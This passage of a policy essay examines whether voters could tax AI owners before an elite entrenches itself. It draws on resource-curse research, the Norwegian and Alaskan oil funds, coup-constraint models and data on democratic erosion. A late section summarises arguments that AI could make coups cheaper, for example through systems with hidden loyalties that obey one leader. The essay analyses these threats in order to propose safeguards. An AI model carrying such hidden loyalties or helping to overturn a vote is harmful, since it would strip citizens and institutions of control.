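Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, ran the first well-known statistical test. He compared each country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 10, with its oil exports five years earlier, using 2,183 yearly observations from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He also accounted for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic the country had been before.

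Countries that relied more on oil became less democratic. Ross estimated that oil lowered the score of a country as reliant on it as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points on the ten-point democracy scale. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This difference fits the leverage argument, because farming employs many people and brings the state little revenue that is easy to collect.

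The damage was smaller in richer countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovered enough oil to export $10 billion worth a year. His model predicted a loss of 0.93 points after five years if the country's income had been $800 a head, but only 0.16 points if it had been $8,000. He saw no clear harm to democracy from large discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

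Ross describes several ways oil might have this effect. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends them. It can also buy support or pay for a larger security force. The tax explanation is disputed. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had led people to demand democracy, though heavy taxes had caused revolts.

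#### Haber and Menaldo's challenge

Comparing countries can mislead if oil-rich countries already differed from others before they had oil. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it exported oil, so its lack of democracy may owe more to its earlier history than to oil. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country only with its own past, a method called fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that when he tried this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

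Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this comparison with much longer records, some going back to 1800, and found no evidence that oil held back democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. They objected that Haber and Menaldo had judged the oil countries without a comparison group. Many oil countries did become more democratic, but countries without oil moved further in that direction. Andersen and Ross also found that the effect of oil had changed over time:

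- Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate.
- After 1980, those without it became democratic more than twice as often.
- With a higher threshold for counting a country as an oil producer, the difference was fivefold.

The later effect remained when they compared countries with their own past. They think it arose because governments took control of the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. In the 1970s, almost every oil-exporting country in the developing world nationalised its oil industry.

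The oil data complicate the case for taxing AI. The political harm appeared once oil money went to governments instead of private companies, and voters who taxed AI would also be moving its income from private owners to the government. Leaving the money with AI's owners would do little to protect voters either, since voters would get no share of it and the owners could spend it on politics.

#### Is the effect different in democracies?

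Andersen and Ross studied whether dictatorships became democratic, but the question about AI is whether existing democracies would stay responsive. Wiens, Poast and Clark studied both dictatorships and democracies in *The Political Resource Curse*. Using data on 166 countries from as early as 1816 up to 2006, they estimated how a rise in dependence on natural resources changed a country's chance of being a democracy the following year.

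For a dictatorship as dependent on resources as Saudi Arabia, a 10% rise in dependence reduced that chance by about 12%, for example from 5% to 4.4%. For countries that were already democracies, the effect was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wiens and colleagues think timing explains the difference, because leaders whom people can already remove can't easily use a sudden flow of money to escape control.

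This is the best statistical evidence in the optimists' favour, but it comes from democracies that depended only modestly on resources. Every country in the most dependent group was a dictatorship, and Norway was in the low-dependence group. Wiens and colleagues estimated the effect for a democracy that got a quarter of its income from resources, but they had to extrapolate from less dependent ones. A country could depend on AI for much more than a quarter of its income.

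They also measured only whether a country counted as a democracy, so a state that held free elections but ignored what voters wanted the rest of the time would have qualified. Their result is therefore much better evidence against the collapse of democracy than against the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The theory behind the study is less reassuring. Wiens and colleagues follow earlier scholars who argue that rulers accepted limits on their power because they needed taxes from people who could hide or move their wealth. If that is how democracy arose, a government funded by AI companies would have a strong reason to bargain with them and little reason to bargain with anyone else.

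### Can oil money protect democracy?

Oil money can also make the rich less afraid of elections. Dunning's *Crude Democracy* models a country where a poor majority sets taxes and decides how to spend the oil money, and a rich elite then decides whether to support a coup. If the majority wants to spend 100, it may have to take all of it from the rich when there is no oil, but only 20 when oil provides the other 80. With oil, the rich therefore have less to gain from ending democracy.

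Oil also makes power more valuable, because whoever takes over the state can keep the 80. Dunning therefore expects oil to help democracy in some countries and damage it in others. It should help most where private wealth is very unequal and the non-oil economy is large.

Venezuela is Dunning's main example. Its democracy survived the 1960s and 1970s, when coups overthrew many others in South America. It became less stable as oil revenue fell in the 1980s and 1990s. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, which summarises Dunning's work, reports that oil and democracy went together elsewhere in Latin America too, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. But Dunning (2008), in *The Democratic Effect of Rents*, reports that oil still favoured dictatorship under average conditions.

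Dunning's argument works because oil money doesn't come out of the elite's own income, whereas AI money would. A majority that took 80 from AI companies would be taking it from the people who might turn against democracy. AI could make the rich less likely to oppose democracy, as oil did, only if the state owned much of it from the start or if the politically powerful rich had made their money in some other way.

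### Norway

In 1963, six years before its first major oil discovery, Norway gave the state ownership of any oil and gas under its part of the seabed. Private companies can extract the oil, but they pay 78% tax on the profits, compared with 22% for ordinary companies. The state also owns about two-thirds of Equinor, the largest producer.

Norway puts its oil income into a fund, which was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 a person, when Drago and Laine wrote. Parliament decides each year how much to spend. Since 2001 it has followed a guideline that limits spending, in normal times, to the fund's expected return, first set at 4% and now at 3%. At 3%, $300,000 a person yields $9,000 a year. The money pays for public services and isn't paid directly to citizens.

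Norwegian voters could elect a parliament that spent the fund faster. The Progress Party campaigned for years to use more of the money. It took over the finance ministry in 2013, but the spending guideline stayed in place, and in 2017 the government lowered it from 4% to 3%. Norwegians have therefore protected their share mainly by leaving most of it invested.

The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, is cautious about copying Norway's example. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and critical newspapers. These institutions are also common in rich democracies that are developing AI, though not all are as strong as Norway's.

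Norway is a weak test of the leverage argument, because its state never stopped needing workers. Around 70% of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil. In Ross's figures for 1995, fuel exports were worth 13% of Norway's GDP, compared with 46% in Kuwait. Even $9,000 a person is far less than most Norwegians earn.

### Alaska

Alaska's government depends on its residents' work much less than most governments do. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax. For decades, oil provided most of the money legislators could freely spend. In 1976, voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a fund. Legislators can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal.

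The yearly dividend gives residents a personal reason to protect the fund. In 1999, after oil prices fell, the state held an advisory vote on using part of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget. The governor and many other politicians supported the plan, which promised to pay dividends first, but more than 80% of voters rejected it.

The victory didn't last. The governor vetoed half the dividend money in 2016, and in 2018 legislators began regularly using the fund's earnings to pay for ordinary government. Voters that year elected a new governor who had promised full dividends under the old formula, but the legislature has kept paying less. The dividend now competes with schools and other services for money, so opponents of a large dividend can also claim to be defending the public.

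Alaskans have been less willing to raise taxes on oil companies. In 2014 they narrowly voted to keep a law that had cut oil taxes, and in 2020 about 58% rejected a tax increase on the largest oil fields. Oil companies paid for large campaigns in both votes, and some Alaskans worked in the industry or feared that it would invest less if taxes rose. A dividend can therefore be popular without producing majority support for the tax that funds it.

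Alaska has remained a democracy, but as a U.S. state it could hardly have become anything else. The U.S. Constitution and federal courts protect its elections, and its residents can move to another state if their government treats them badly.

### The dispute over Norway

In an online debate about the intelligence curse, one participant argued that the right comparison was a rich country that was already democratic when it found a new source of wealth, rather than countries such as Congo and Nigeria. The only example this participant knew of was Norway, which had not become more autocratic. The participant expected that even if oil grew to 95% of Norway's economy, democracy would survive and the poorest tenth of Norwegians would live better than the richest tenth in any large Western country do today.

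Part of the argument is that very rich people might see little point in risking everything to take more, because a second billion dollars improves a person's life much less than the first million did. Drago and Laine reply that greed has no natural limit and that countries have become more hostile to each other despite record wealth. People might also want power for reasons other than money, such as fear of a rival group.

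Others in the debate thought ideals could outweigh economic incentives only for a time. A state might pay a basic income for years or decades, until the people in charge began to ask why they were supporting a population they didn't need. Another participant doubted that either Norway or Congo was strong evidence, because the two countries differ in many ways besides their institutions.

The optimist conceded that Norway was a single case and that oil had never come close to 95% of its economy. Norway's survival as a democracy is weak evidence by itself, because it would be unsurprising even if half of the democracies in its position failed. But Britain, Canada and the United States also stayed democratic while producing a lot of oil. If each of the four had independently had an even chance of staying democratic, all four would have done so only one time in sixteen. That is decent evidence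 that oil wealth doesn't usually destroy an established democracy, but all four states still needed their people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

Rulers have sometimes shared oil wealth even without elections. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil and gas income per person, around $8,000, and each had the same autocrat for decades. Drago and Laine quote figures from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog showing that between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a serious threat of revolt, so Oman is poor evidence that rulers share wealth out of kindness. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and armed drones to make revolt much less threatening to rulers.

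### How AI differs from oil

| | Norwegian oil | Advanced AI in a rich democracy | Voters' position compared with Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| First owner | The state | Mostly private companies | Weaker |
| Can it move abroad? | No | Models and profits can, buildings can't | Weaker |
| Will it run out? | Yes | No | Weaker |
| Does the state still need its people? | Yes | Less as AI improves | Weaker |
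| Main buyers | Foreign customers | Foreign and domestic customers | Stronger at first |

For redistribution, the most important difference between Norway's oil and an AI economy is ownership. Norwegians didn't have to take their oil from existing owners. Oil companies knew the terms when they arrived and could decline to drill. In an AI economy, the majority would have to take income from people who already owned it and could pay for lawyers, lobbyists and campaigns. A government could still set terms in advance, as Norway did, by taking shares in return for public support, which Syed and colleagues suggest.

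Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop their people's skills. Drago and Laine point to Saudi Arabia, which has begun to encourage other industries and reform its treatment of women as it prepares for a world that buys less oil. A state funded by AI would have no similar reason to prepare to depend on human workers again.

Even the most neglectful oil state needs some people to run its wells, offices and army. AI and robots could eventually do those jobs too, so the evidence from oil states may understate the danger. But it may also overstate the danger, because most of the countries that oil harmed were poor dictatorships, while several leading AI countries are rich democracies with long experience of voting governments out.

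People could keep some leverage as customers for a while. An oil exporter can sell to foreigners even if its people are penniless, but an AI company that serves shoppers at home loses sales when those shoppers lose their wages, so it might support cash payments to them. Drago and Laine expect this leverage to be temporary, since AI companies could increasingly sell to governments, the very rich and one another.

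## When would an elite overturn the vote rather than pay?

A government that still answers to its voters can pass a heavy tax on AI, but the owners still have to comply. If they can't avoid the tax or buy enough influence to repeal it, they might try to replace the government with one that won't tax them.

### The highest tax an elite would accept

In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that redistribution can endanger democracy by giving a rich elite a reason to overthrow it. In the later book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, they derive the coup constraint, which sets the highest tax a majority can impose before the elite would rather overturn democracy than pay.

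In the basic model, the elite can always carry out a coup, but the upheaval destroys a share *f* of its income. The elite then sets the tax itself and chooses zero. Let *y* be an owner's income and *t* the tax rate. The owner keeps (1 − *f*)*y* after a coup. Under democracy the owner keeps (1 − *t*)*y*, plus an equal share of the revenue. A tiny elite can ignore that share. If 1,000 owners and 100 million other people divide the money equally, the owners get back about $1 of every $100,000 they pay. They therefore prefer a coup when:

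(1 − *f*)*y* > (1 − *t*)*y*

This holds whenever *t* is greater than *f*, so the majority can take at most about *f*.

A larger elite would accept higher taxes before overturning the vote. Suppose a fifth of the population earns 60% of the income, and taxes do the same damage as in the earlier example with *c* = 1. A 40% tax then costs the elite only about 29% of its income, because its members get some of their money back through the equal payments. AI would remove this offset by concentrating income in fewer hands.

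AI could also lower *f*. Suppose before AI the owners receive 40 of a national income of 100, and a coup would cost them 40% of their income. The majority can safely take 16, which raises its own income from 60 to 76. AI then raises the owners' share of national income to 95% and lowers *f* to 5%.

| | National income | Owners' income before tax | Highest safe tax | Majority's income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
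| Before AI | 100 | 40 | 40% | 76 |
| With AI, income doubles | 200 | 190 | 5% | 19.5 |
| With AI, income grows eightfold | 800 | 760 | 5% | 78 |
| With AI, income grows twentyfold | 2,000 | 1,900 | 5% | 195 |

The economy has to grow almost eightfold before the majority is as well off as it was. If *f* had stayed at 40%, the majority would have 344 after eightfold growth instead of 78. Enough growth can therefore make the majority richer even when it has almost no power to tax, but it gets only a small part of what it could have had.

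Nobody has measured *f* for a modern democracy, so the numbers are only illustrations. But the limit would probably matter if *f* were near 5%. With an income a tenth of the mean, the selfish median voter in the earlier example wanted a tax of 30% or 90%, depending on how much damage taxes did.

### When owners don't believe the promise

A tax below *f* is safe only if the elite expects it to stay there. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite's chance to seize power is temporary. For example, the army might take the elite's side during an economic crisis and return to barracks a year later. Voters can promise a lower tax while the danger lasts, but afterwards they will want the old rate back. Because the elite knows this, it may seize power while it still has the chance.

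Suppose voters want a 60% tax and there is an even chance that they will keep a promise to set a lower rate. If a coup would cost the owners 40% of their income (*f* = 40%), voters can prevent one by promising a rate of at most 20%, because the owners then expect to pay 40%, the average of 20% and 60%. If *f* is 5%, even a promise of no tax fails unless the owners are about 92% sure that voters will keep it, because an 8% chance of paying 60% has an expected cost of about 5% of their income. When a coup costs less, voters therefore have to promise a lower tax, and the owners have to be more confident that voters will keep the promise.

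Chile's president Salvador Allende tried to keep the army loyal by giving soldiers larger raises than civilians in equivalent jobs. The army overthrew him anyway in 1973. The political scientist Leonard Wantchekon argues that in El Salvador in the 1990s, parties that represented the majority offered voters less redistribution because they feared a coup. If he is right, the lack of high-tax proposals in those free elections didn't mean that voters opposed high taxes.

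The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that a group accepts democracy only if it has a reasonable chance of winning. A few thousand AI owners could never win an election with their own votes, so on his view they would always be a danger to democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson disagree, because an elite strong enough to overthrow a government can usually get concessions from it without holding office.

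A constitution can make such concessions more believable. In their chapter *Our Argument*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) suggest that Chile's democracy may have lasted after 1990 partly because the outgoing dictatorship had given conservative rural areas extra seats. The result was a more stable democracy that redistributed less. By the same reasoning, California's ban on new wealth taxes gives billionaires there less reason to fear elections. A constitutional ceiling on the tax rate might reassure owners at a lower cost to everyone else than a ban, if the ceiling were below *f*.

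### Would people with enough gamble for more?

In the debate over Norway, optimists reply that very rich people wouldn't risk what they have to get more. That depends on how much more satisfaction extra money would bring them.

Suppose that a successful coup costs its plotters nothing, but that any attempt has a 5% chance of failing and leaving them with nothing. Suppose also that an owner with income *y* gets satisfaction of 1 − *e*^(−*y*). An income of 1 then provides 63% of the maximum satisfaction, an income of 3 provides 95%, and an income of 10 provides more than 99.99%.

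An owner with an income of 10 who backs a coup has a 95% chance of almost complete satisfaction. A guaranteed income of 3 is just as good, so the owner accepts a tax of up to about 70%. An owner with an income of 100 also needs to keep only 3 and accepts up to about 97%. If satisfaction instead rises in proportion to income, a 95% chance of keeping 100 is worth the same as a guaranteed 95, and the owner accepts at most 5%.

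Two intermediate cases are less encouraging for the optimists. If satisfaction grows with the square root of income, each extra dollar adds less than the one before, but the total never levels off. Economists often assume that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of income, which rises even more slowly. The logarithm is undefined at zero, so in that row failure leaves the owner with an income of 1.

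| How satisfaction rises with income | Highest tax accepted at income 10 | At income 100 | At income 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 70% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| Logarithm | 11% | 21% | 50% |
| Square root | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| In proportion | 5% | 5% | 5% |

So growth will make owners accept very high taxes only if extra money becomes almost worthless to them. It isn't enough for a second billion to matter less than the first. Boix cites research finding that extra income adds less to people's life satisfaction as they get richer. That finding fits the logarithm at least as well as it fits a curve that levels off.

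The difference grows if AI makes coups safer. With a 0.1% risk of failure, an owner with an income of 100 whose satisfaction levels off still accepts a tax of 93%. If satisfaction instead grows logarithmically with income, the highest tax the owner accepts falls from 21% to about 0.5%.

The optimists' argument also requires nearly every owner to be content. If each of 100 owners had a 2% chance of being insatiable, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was. One ambitious billionaire can't do much alone today, but that may depend on how many other people a coup requires.

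#### Power and rank

Some things people want don't become more plentiful as the economy grows. A country has only one government and one richest person. An owner who has lost interest in money might still want to decide what the country teaches its children or whether it goes to war. According to this objection, an owner's satisfaction never levels off because there are always rivals for these things.

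The desire to stay richer than others is, on its own, a weak motive for resisting a tax, because the richest owner is still the richest if every owner pays the same rate. It becomes stronger if competitors abroad pay less. The desire for power is a harder problem for the optimists, because a coup gives its leaders control of the state, which no tax cut can. Boix notes that AI might one day let a central planner do the work of markets. Whoever controlled the state would then decide who got what, so losing an election would mean losing far more than it does now.

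Fear, like ambition, can lead an elite to overturn the vote. An owner who would happily pay the tax may still try to seize power if a rival seems about to do so, or if the next government might send AI owners to prison. Abundance doesn't do much to reduce either fear. A majority could ease the fear of prison by making clear that it wanted to tax the owners, not imprison them.

### What has happened in rich democracies

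The historical record offers some reassurance. In Boix's count, which ends in 2007, no democracy with an average income above $10,000 collapsed. He also cites his study with Pablo Beramendi and Daniel Stegmueller of every sovereign country since 1900, in which they found that inequality makes democracy less stable in poor countries but not in highly developed ones. They argue that this is because a tax hardly hurts people who are already very rich.

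The elites who supported coups in poor countries were often rich. A large Argentine landowner had far more money than an ordinary person in a country with an average income of $10,000. If satisfaction levelled off at a comfortable income, such people would have had little reason to fight over taxes. Some may have feared losing everything, which would give even a contented person a reason to act.

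Coups are also risky in rich countries, whether or not people are content, because a modern economy stops working if engineers, clerks and lorry drivers stay at home. Whoever seizes power may find little left to own. We can't separate this explanation from Boix's using the historical record, because rich democracies have always had both wealthy elites and indispensable workers. AI could remove the need for the workers while leaving the wealth in place.

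*Economic Origins of Democratic Breakdown* covers 139 countries from 1972 to 2007 and finds fewer military coups where taxes were more redistributive. The theory that redistribution provokes coups seems to predict the opposite. However, governments that fear a coup may keep taxes low, as Wantchekon thinks parties did in El Salvador, while governments that feel safe can raise them. High taxes would then go with few coups even if redistribution could provoke them. The finding is therefore better evidence that many democracies can tax heavily without danger than that no tax could be dangerous.

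### Leaders who dismantle democracy from office

Since 2007, elected leaders have become a greater threat to democracy than generals. A president or prime minister wins a fair election, then harasses the press, weakens the courts, ignores the legislature and casts doubt on elections. Political scientists call this democratic erosion. It is deliberate, unlike a gradual loss of responsiveness that nobody planned.

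High average income no longer looks like reliable protection. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States are among the 44. The researchers work with the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which asks thousands of experts to rate countries. In 2020 the institute concluded that Hungary was no longer a democracy, although the country's average income was by then above Boix's threshold.

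Nord and colleagues also found that in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years, the United States was no longer a liberal democracy, meaning a country with free elections and with courts and a legislature that can restrain its government. Their score for how well Congress restrains the president fell by a third, to its lowest level in more than a century. They rated American elections as stable "for now", and in November 2026 the opposition won control of Congress. Boix's finding therefore still holds for the United States if democracy means elections that a government can lose, but less clearly if it also means limits on what the winner can do.

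#### Inequality and erosion

Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, looked for what eroding democracies have in common. They studied 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020, which lasted nine years on average. Income inequality was among the strongest predictors:

| Country with this level of inequality | Predicted chance that democracy is eroding in a given year |
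|---|---|
| Sweden | 4% |
| United States | 8.4% |
| South Africa | 31% |

The link between inequality and democratic erosion appeared in more than 100 versions of the analysis. The share of wealth held by the richest 1% predicted erosion slightly better than other measures, which is a bad sign for an economy where a few people own the AI. National income gave weak protection at best, and old democracies were vulnerable too.

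Rau and Stokes think reverse causation is unlikely, but their study can't prove that inequality causes democratic erosion. It also leaves out democracies that fell to coups, so it doesn't test the coup constraint. They suggest that inequality divides voters and makes them cynical about institutions, and that voters then elect someone who promises to sweep those institutions away. This is almost the reverse of Acemoglu and Robinson's mechanism, because the danger comes from too little redistribution.

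Both accounts could be right. The owners might seize power if the majority taxes them too heavily, but taxing them too lightly might leave so much inequality that voters elect a leader who ends democracy. Rau and Stokes measured inequality after taxes and benefits, so a government could lower the predicted risk by redistributing. AI would narrow the range of safe tax rates if it lowered the highest rate the owners would tolerate without seizing power and raised the rate needed to keep inequality moderate. If *f* fell far enough, there might be no safe tax rate.

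AI owners could also escape a tax through erosion, by supporting a candidate who is already attacking the courts and asking for low taxes in return. This is probably easier than a coup, because it never forces soldiers or judges to choose sides on a single day, and each step may look legal. By the reasoning of the coup constraint, the highest tax a majority can safely set depends on the easiest way to overturn democracy, which may not involve an army.

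### Why AI could make seizing power cheaper

Until now, a small group that wanted to take over a country has needed many soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them might refuse, warn someone or change sides. If a plot needs 100 people and each has a 99% chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them will is 37%. If it needs five people, the chance is 95%. Real plots can survive some refusals, and people influence each other's decisions, but when a plot needs fewer people, fewer people can make it fail by refusing.

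In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that coups have always required the cooperation of people who could refuse, and that advanced AI could do those people's work. The danger would be greatest if the systems obeyed one leader rather than the law, if they had hidden loyalties, or if only a few people could use the most capable ones. The leaders of such a coup might be heads of government or military commanders as well as company executives.

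Carvalho makes a similar argument about what happens after a seizure of power. Fear of unrest once helped persuade European elites to share wealth and power, but strikes and crowds would be much less of a threat to new rulers whose factories and security forces ran without people.

Surveillance could also stop protests before they grew. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that the purchases helped reduce later unrest. China has exported the technology to many countries, especially dictatorships and weak democracies. Boix adds that better information lets a government single out its opponents. Targeting them provokes less public anger than indiscriminate violence and is less likely to lead to foreign sanctions, so it weakens two more deterrents to ruling by force.

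AI might also make rich people's assets easier to keep through turmoil. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that landowners have been more willing than industrialists to support coups, partly because land still yields crops after a coup, while a factory depends on the cooperation of workers, suppliers and customers. A fully automated data centre is somewhat like a farm because it doesn't need a willing workforce, but it still needs replacement chips, electricity and customers. An owner whose chips come from abroad could lose much more than 5% of their income if other governments stopped the supply.

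The effect of AI on *f* will be hard to judge in advance, which is itself a danger. In the model, voters and owners both know what a coup would cost, so voters can keep the tax just below that level. In reality, nobody will have seen an automated security force take part in a coup. If voters think *f* is 30% and the owners think it is 5%, a 20% tax will seem moderate to the voters, but the owners will expect to lose less from a coup. The owners might be wrong about their chances, but a failed coup can still do a great deal of harm.

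### What would raise the cost again

A state can keep *f* high by ensuring that no small group can use force without the consent of many others. For example, it could require officers from separate chains of command to approve the use of automated weapons, or keep enough human soldiers and officials that their refusal would still matter. These safeguards would give up some of the savings from automation. They would also delay the use of force, which a government facing a foreign rival may be reluctant to accept. A government that plans to stay in power illegally has a strong reason to reject them.

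AI systems could also refuse to help overturn a vote. If the systems running a country's police and ministries reliably rejected unlawful orders, plotters could face millions of refusals, in place of those that the replaced human staff might have made. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers build in such limits and that outsiders check for hidden loyalties. The protection depends on those checks because copies of the same AI system might all obey or refuse together, which a human army rarely does. A single successful act of tampering could therefore remove the protection from every copy at once.

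Spreading control of advanced AI among more people would also help. Carvalho recommends strong competition policy and, for rich countries outside the United States, AI systems of their own. If several companies had systems of similar quality, none could easily overpower the others or cripple its critics by cutting off their access. But Carvalho expects cheap, widely available AI to solve only part of the problem, because AI would still reduce elites' need for human workers.

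Owners also have reason to distrust one another and whoever leads the coup. The new ruler may demand money too, although the simple model assumes that a coup ends the tax. Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then its richest man, in 2003 and later broke up his oil company. If a coup costs owners 5% of their income and they expect the new ruler to take 20% of the rest, they keep only 76%. They would do better under any democratic tax below 24%. Courts that protect owners from arbitrary seizure give them something to lose in a coup, so the rule of law can make a heavy tax less likely to provoke one, though it can also make the tax harder to pass.

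Acemoglu and Robinson argue that parties, unions and other associations also make coups harder, because they can coordinate resistance and would lose everything they had built under democracy. AI would weaken unions, but parties, churches and neighbourhood groups don't depend on employment. If the economy could run without their members, these groups would have less power than strikers have now, but they could still make the country harder to govern and warn foreign governments that the new rulers lacked support.

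Protecting democracy from AI's owners can make it more vulnerable to politicians. A government might nationalise the most dangerous systems, or put them under military control, to stop companies from using them to seize power. A president who had already weakened Congress and the courts would then command those systems. So the state also needs to divide control of them among institutions that the president can't dismiss.

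## Would the correction come in time?

Safeguards against a seizure of power, like taxes on AI's owners, are useful only if a majority adopts them while it still can. Elections can therefore work as a correction only if AI hurts enough voters to elect a redistributive government before the elite consolidates power. After that, voting can no longer reverse the elite's position.

### What would consolidation look like?

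The elite could consolidate its power by military, legal or economic means. Once the police and army run on machines that obey a few people, those people can ignore an election. If owners won a constitutional amendment forbidding taxes on capital, thirteen American states could block its repeal, however large the national majority against the amendment. And if a few AI companies funded the state and ran its hospitals and payment systems, any government would back down when they threatened to stop.

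Unlike an amendment, a ministry's growing dependence on one supplier probably wouldn't cause a public argument. The only sure test of whether a country is past the point of consolidation is for a majority to try to take a share of the elite's wealth and fail. In years when nobody tries, such a country may hold the same elections as one that isn't past that point. Even a failure is hard to interpret. California's voters rejected a billionaire tax and France's parliament voted down a popular one, but voters in both places can try again.

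There may be no single date when it becomes too late, either. The chance that a vote could still succeed might fall from 90% to 70% in one year and to 40% in the next, without any memorable event. State revenue is one warning sign. Taxes on employment made up just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024, according to Dorrell, and 46% in Britain. If AI halved total wages and tax rates stayed the same, the American government would lose about a third of its revenue just as more people needed help. It would have to borrow or turn to the AI companies, giving them more leverage at a time when workers had less.

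### A worked example

Suppose 5% of voters have lost their livelihoods to AI, the share doubles every year, and a new tax takes a year to pass and come into effect.

| Year | Voters who have lost their livelihood | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | |
| 1 | 10% | |
| 2 | 20% | Election |
| 3 | 40% | |
| 4 | 80% | Election |
| 5 | | A tax passed after the second election starts |

The losers become a majority after about three years and four months, then wait eight months for an election and another year for the tax. They succeed with a year to spare if consolidation comes in year 6, but if it comes halfway through year 4, they get nothing despite winning the election in a landslide.

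Redistribution could win even the first election, because people who still have jobs can vote for it too. If all the losers supported it, it would need three in eight of the other voters to reach half. Almost a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt won the presidency with 57% of the vote. But mass unemployment can also help destroy a democracy. Dorrell notes that German unemployment was just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power.

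Faster job losses bring a majority together sooner, but they don't necessarily help it tax the elite before consolidation. Suppose consolidation would have come after five and a half years, six months after the tax started. If AI advanced twice as fast, the number of people who had lost their livelihood would double every six months, and consolidation would come after two years and nine months. By the election at the two-year mark, 80% of voters would have lost their livelihood. But the tax would still take a year to introduce, so it would start three months after consolidation.

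Job losses depend on how quickly ordinary employers adopt AI, which can take years because they have to reorganise their work around it. How soon the elite can entrench itself may depend more on what the best systems can do, and a small group could use those systems long before the average firm does. The elite's position could then become irreversible while most voters still had jobs and saw no emergency.

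### When the losses come slowly

AI might instead replace one occupation at a time. Suppose that 2% of workers lose their livelihood each year, beginning with translators and then bookkeepers, and that each takes five years to find a comparable job or retire. The share of workers in difficulty would rise to 10% and stay there, even though half of the workforce would have been displaced after 25 years, if nobody was displaced twice. Margalit found that people's support for welfare faded as they found work after the financial crisis, so workers displaced earlier may not vote with those displaced later.

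The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects something close to this. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In June he described the 9% as about 15 million workers over a decade. At that pace, even if no displaced worker found another job, displacement would take about 55 years to reach half of the workforce. However, the estimate assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%, which would be far too low if AI could do nearly all work.

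Briggs also found that automation tends to eliminate jobs during recessions rather than steadily. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew. It fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never returned to its earlier level. A recession could therefore make gradual job losses sudden and give the people who lost work a reason to vote together. But they might blame the recession rather than AI, and accept temporary help for losses that turned out to be permanent.

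### How fast have democracies acted?

The United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13, 2020. Within two weeks, Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion, with a Senate vote of 96 to 0. Most adults were due $1,200, and the first payments reached bank accounts in mid-April.

This was possible partly because the cause was obvious and struck nearly every legislator's district within the same few weeks. The tax authority also already had many people's bank details. Congress borrowed the money and helped large companies too, so no rich group had a reason to fight the law. A heavy tax on AI's owners would face determined opposition from the start.

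Relief payments also did not change who owned assets. By August 2020, American share prices had passed their pre-pandemic record, so shareholders were generally richer than before. The payments were also easy to end. In 2021 Congress expanded a tax credit for families and paid part of it monthly from July to December, then let the expansion lapse. Child poverty, on the Census Bureau measure that counts such benefits, rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022, partly because other pandemic aid had ended too.

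Lasting programmes have taken longer. Roosevelt won in November 1932, Congress passed the Social Security Act in August 1935, and the first monthly pensions arrived in January 1940. In the worked example, a correction delayed by seven years would have come too late.

The federal income tax took longer still. After the Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1895, Congress waited until 1909 to propose a constitutional amendment, and the states ratified it in 1913. Some conservative senators had voted for the amendment to head off an ordinary income tax law, expecting the states to reject it. The top rate started at only 7% but reached 77% by 1918. World War I made that increase politically possible, but it would have been much harder without a tax already in place.

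Governments have sometimes acquired companies in days. When the insurer AIG was about to fail in September 2008, the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion in return for a government stake of almost 80%. The shareholders accepted because they might otherwise have lost everything. The government sold its last shares in 2012. A thriving AI company wouldn't need a rescue, so a government would have to bargain with something else, such as permits, public contracts or protection from foreign rivals.

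### Where the race stood in late 2026

#### Jobs

Few Americans had lost their livelihood to AI by the end of 2026. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) puts unemployment at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, but *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million, so the lower rate did not mean that more people had jobs. An ageing population and lower immigration explain at least part of this. Hourly wages grew by 3% while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker got slightly poorer without losing a job.

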